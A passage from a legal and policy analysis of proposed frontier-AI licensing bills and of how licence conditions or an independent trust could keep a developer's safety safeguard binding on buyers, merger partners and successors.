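As of early December 2026, no country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch, but those rules do not cover research that a company keeps to itself. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced in August that five Democratic senators had written to the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards.

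Licensing proposals predate the current bills. A 2023 Senate framework published by Sen. Blumenthal's office would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body and to maintain testing and incident reporting as a condition of their licence. The 2026 proposals differ in what needs permission, which determines whether they would apply to B and C.

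The Ban Superintelligence Act is closest to the nuclear model. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would grant permits to work on "advanced" AI, a term its secretary would define and could revise. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. C would need a permit before training an advanced model, whatever A's policy said about affiliates.

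Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a "full-on licensing regime". But approval to release a model is different from permission to own or run one. B might be able to buy A's approved model without applying for anything, unless the law also required consent to transfers. The bill's text would need to be checked for such a rule.

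The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license the outside organisations that verify developers' safety work, not the developers themselves, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill would also allow a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Counting by the day settles a question that California's SB 53 leaves open. Even so, skipping the safeguard for 90 days would cost A only $90 million, less than a third of what it would save. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill defines a frontier developer by the training it does, as SB 53 does, so a buyer that only runs A's weights could again fall outside the definition.

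Hashim and colleagues consider a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest, although it is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let officials limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Dario Amodei's outline of November 30 would give the government similar powers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested letting the government block training or releases, and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. As they describe it, a developer would not need a licence to begin work, but the government could stop it. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. None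 of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, although Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls the wait experimental. A buyer of Anthropic's weights would not have to observe it.

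### What licensing would cost

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses making many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those anyone can download and modify.

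Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. The NRC charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. A fee of that size would be 0.05% of A's revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies. But exemptions would give A another way to avoid the safeguard, by selling its weights to a company small enough to qualify.

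Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's June proposal for a mandatory federal evaluation before release. She called its audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups reaching the frontier. Under the proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further the same month, proposing that the government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

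Either plan needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites the lack of tests as a reason to license private verifiers instead of having the government test models. Khan suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Her suggestion seems better suited to a licence with real consequences, because a private verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to please developers.

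A government laboratory would still need the developers' help. Under OpenAI's proposal, the agency would develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier plan partly because Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. That conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not show that the rules would be bad.

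Delay may cost A more than fees would. If the safeguard delays A's model by 90 days and this costs $300 million, each day costs about $3.3 million. A further 60-day review would cost another $200 million, and a review as long as Exelon's would cost about $900 million. A might then move its training to a country without licensing. The government could reduce that incentive by also requiring a licence to sell access to its own residents, but it could not control what A's foreign affiliate did elsewhere.

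### Company A with an operating licence

Suppose Congress requires a licence to train, hold or run any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires consent before a licence holder changes owners. Suppose also that the regulator makes the safeguard a condition of A's licence.

B then needs its own licence before it takes a copy of the weights. It also needs one if it only hires A's researchers to train a similar model, which A's charter and contracts could not prevent. D needs consent to acquire A, whether A disappears in the merger or survives under D's ownership. C has to apply for a licence before it starts training, even though it has never signed anything. The condition in A's licence stays in force even if A deletes the clause from its safety policy, and A cannot decide for itself what the condition means.

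The regulator still has to choose to use these powers. It could grant B a licence with a cheaper safeguard, or relax A's condition after a change of government. A hospital that wanted the original safeguard might get a hearing, but it could not veto the decision.

### Terms attached to the weights

A does not need Congress to put terms in a licence for its weights. Meta did this for Llama 4, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the public can download. Under the Llama 4 Community License Agreement of April 2025:

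- a user cannot transfer its permission to someone else
- anyone who passes on the weights has to include a copy of the agreement
- users have to follow a policy that, among other things, forbids them to remove safety measures
- a company needs separate permission if its products and its affiliates' products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model
- Meta can end the licence if the user breaks it, and the user must then delete the weights

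These terms reach more people than a safety policy does because each new user needs permission to copy the files. But Meta's remedy for a breach depends on whether the term is a condition or only a promise. "You may copy these weights provided that you keep the safeguard" is a condition, so someone who copies them without the safeguard has no permission and may infringe copyright. If the licence instead says "You may copy these weights, and you agree to keep the safeguard", the user has permission to copy, and breaking the promise is normally only a breach of contract, for which the owner may struggle to prove a loss.

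A federal appeals court explained the difference in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product but left out the authors' names and other information that the licence required. The trial judge treated this as a possible breach of contract and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and California contract law usually treats those words as creating a condition. Jacobsen could therefore claim copyright infringement even though he charged nothing for the software.

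Even so, the trial judge again refused an injunction in 2009 because Jacobsen had not offered enough evidence of harm. The parties settled the next year. A well-worded condition would give A a better claim against a careless user, but it would not guarantee an injunction.

The wording is also not enough if the condition is unrelated to copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), Blizzard argued that World of Warcraft players infringed its copyright when they broke its rule against automated play. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the user does something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Conditions against adapting the weights to remove a safeguard or passing them on without the licence fit that test fairly well, but a duty to test outputs every month probably does not.

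All of this assumes that copyright protects weights, which is uncertain. American copyright requires a human author. A's engineers choose the data and the training method, but a computer calculates the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A could argue that the engineers' choices are creative enough, or that weights are a kind of computer program. An opponent could reply that nobody chose the numbers themselves. No American appeals court appears to have settled the question.

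If weights have no copyright, the licence is only a contract and binds only the people who accepted it. Someone who got a copy from a user who broke the licence might owe A nothing. Trade secret law could help if A had kept the weights confidential, but not if it had published them.

### Who owns the rights

A licence binds licensees, and the owner of the weights does not need a licence to use them. A could require every customer to keep the safeguard while running the model without it. If A sold B all its rights in the weights, B could do the same, and could also release the customers from the terms. A successor clause in the licence would not stop B, because B would be using the weights as their owner, not as a licensee.

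A could change this by transferring the rights to an independent trust and taking a licence back. A would then need the trust's permission to run its own model, and the trust could make the safeguard a condition. The Free Software Foundation, an American charity, has used a similar arrangement for decades. Many programmers assign it the copyright in their work on the GNU operating system, and it enforces the software's licence against companies that break it. It sued Cisco in 2008 and settled the following year. However, the foundation lets programmers keep using their own contributions largely as they like, while A's trust would have to restrict A.

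| Event | A owns the rights | The trust owns the rights |
|---|---|---|
| B buys the weights and hires the staff | B can buy the rights too, and waive the terms | B needs the trust's licence to use the weights, but not to train a new model |
| A merges into D | D becomes the owner and can waive the terms | D probably needs the trust's consent to take over A's licence |
| D buys A by a reverse triangular merger | A remains the owner, and D's chosen directors can waive the terms | A may keep its licence unless the licence ends on a change of control |
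| C trains the next model | The licence does not cover a model that C trains from scratch | C owns its model unless it has agreed to assign the rights to the trust |
| A deletes or reinterprets the clause | The terms never bound A | The trust's conditions stay in force, and a court can interpret them |

The trust has an advantage over an ordinary counterparty because American courts generally do not let a company transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the owner's consent. The trust's licence should still mention changes of control, because the courts in *SQL Solutions* and *Meso Scale* disagreed about whether a reverse triangular merger counts as a transfer.

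The same principle may help if A goes bankrupt. In *In re Catapult Entertainment* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that a bankrupt company could not keep its non-exclusive patent licences without the owners' consent. If a court applied that rule to A's weights, A could not sell its licence to the highest bidder over the trust's objection.

A would have to give up its most valuable property to get this protection. Lenders could no longer take the rights as security, and investors would worry that the trust might end the licence over a minor breach. If that worry took 5% off a $100 billion valuation, the arrangement would cost $5 billion, nearly 17 times as much as the safeguard. The trust would also need a contract requiring A to assign it the rights in each new model. If a court decided that copyright does not protect weights, the trust could still enforce its agreement with A, but it might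 have no claim against a stranger who obtained a copy.
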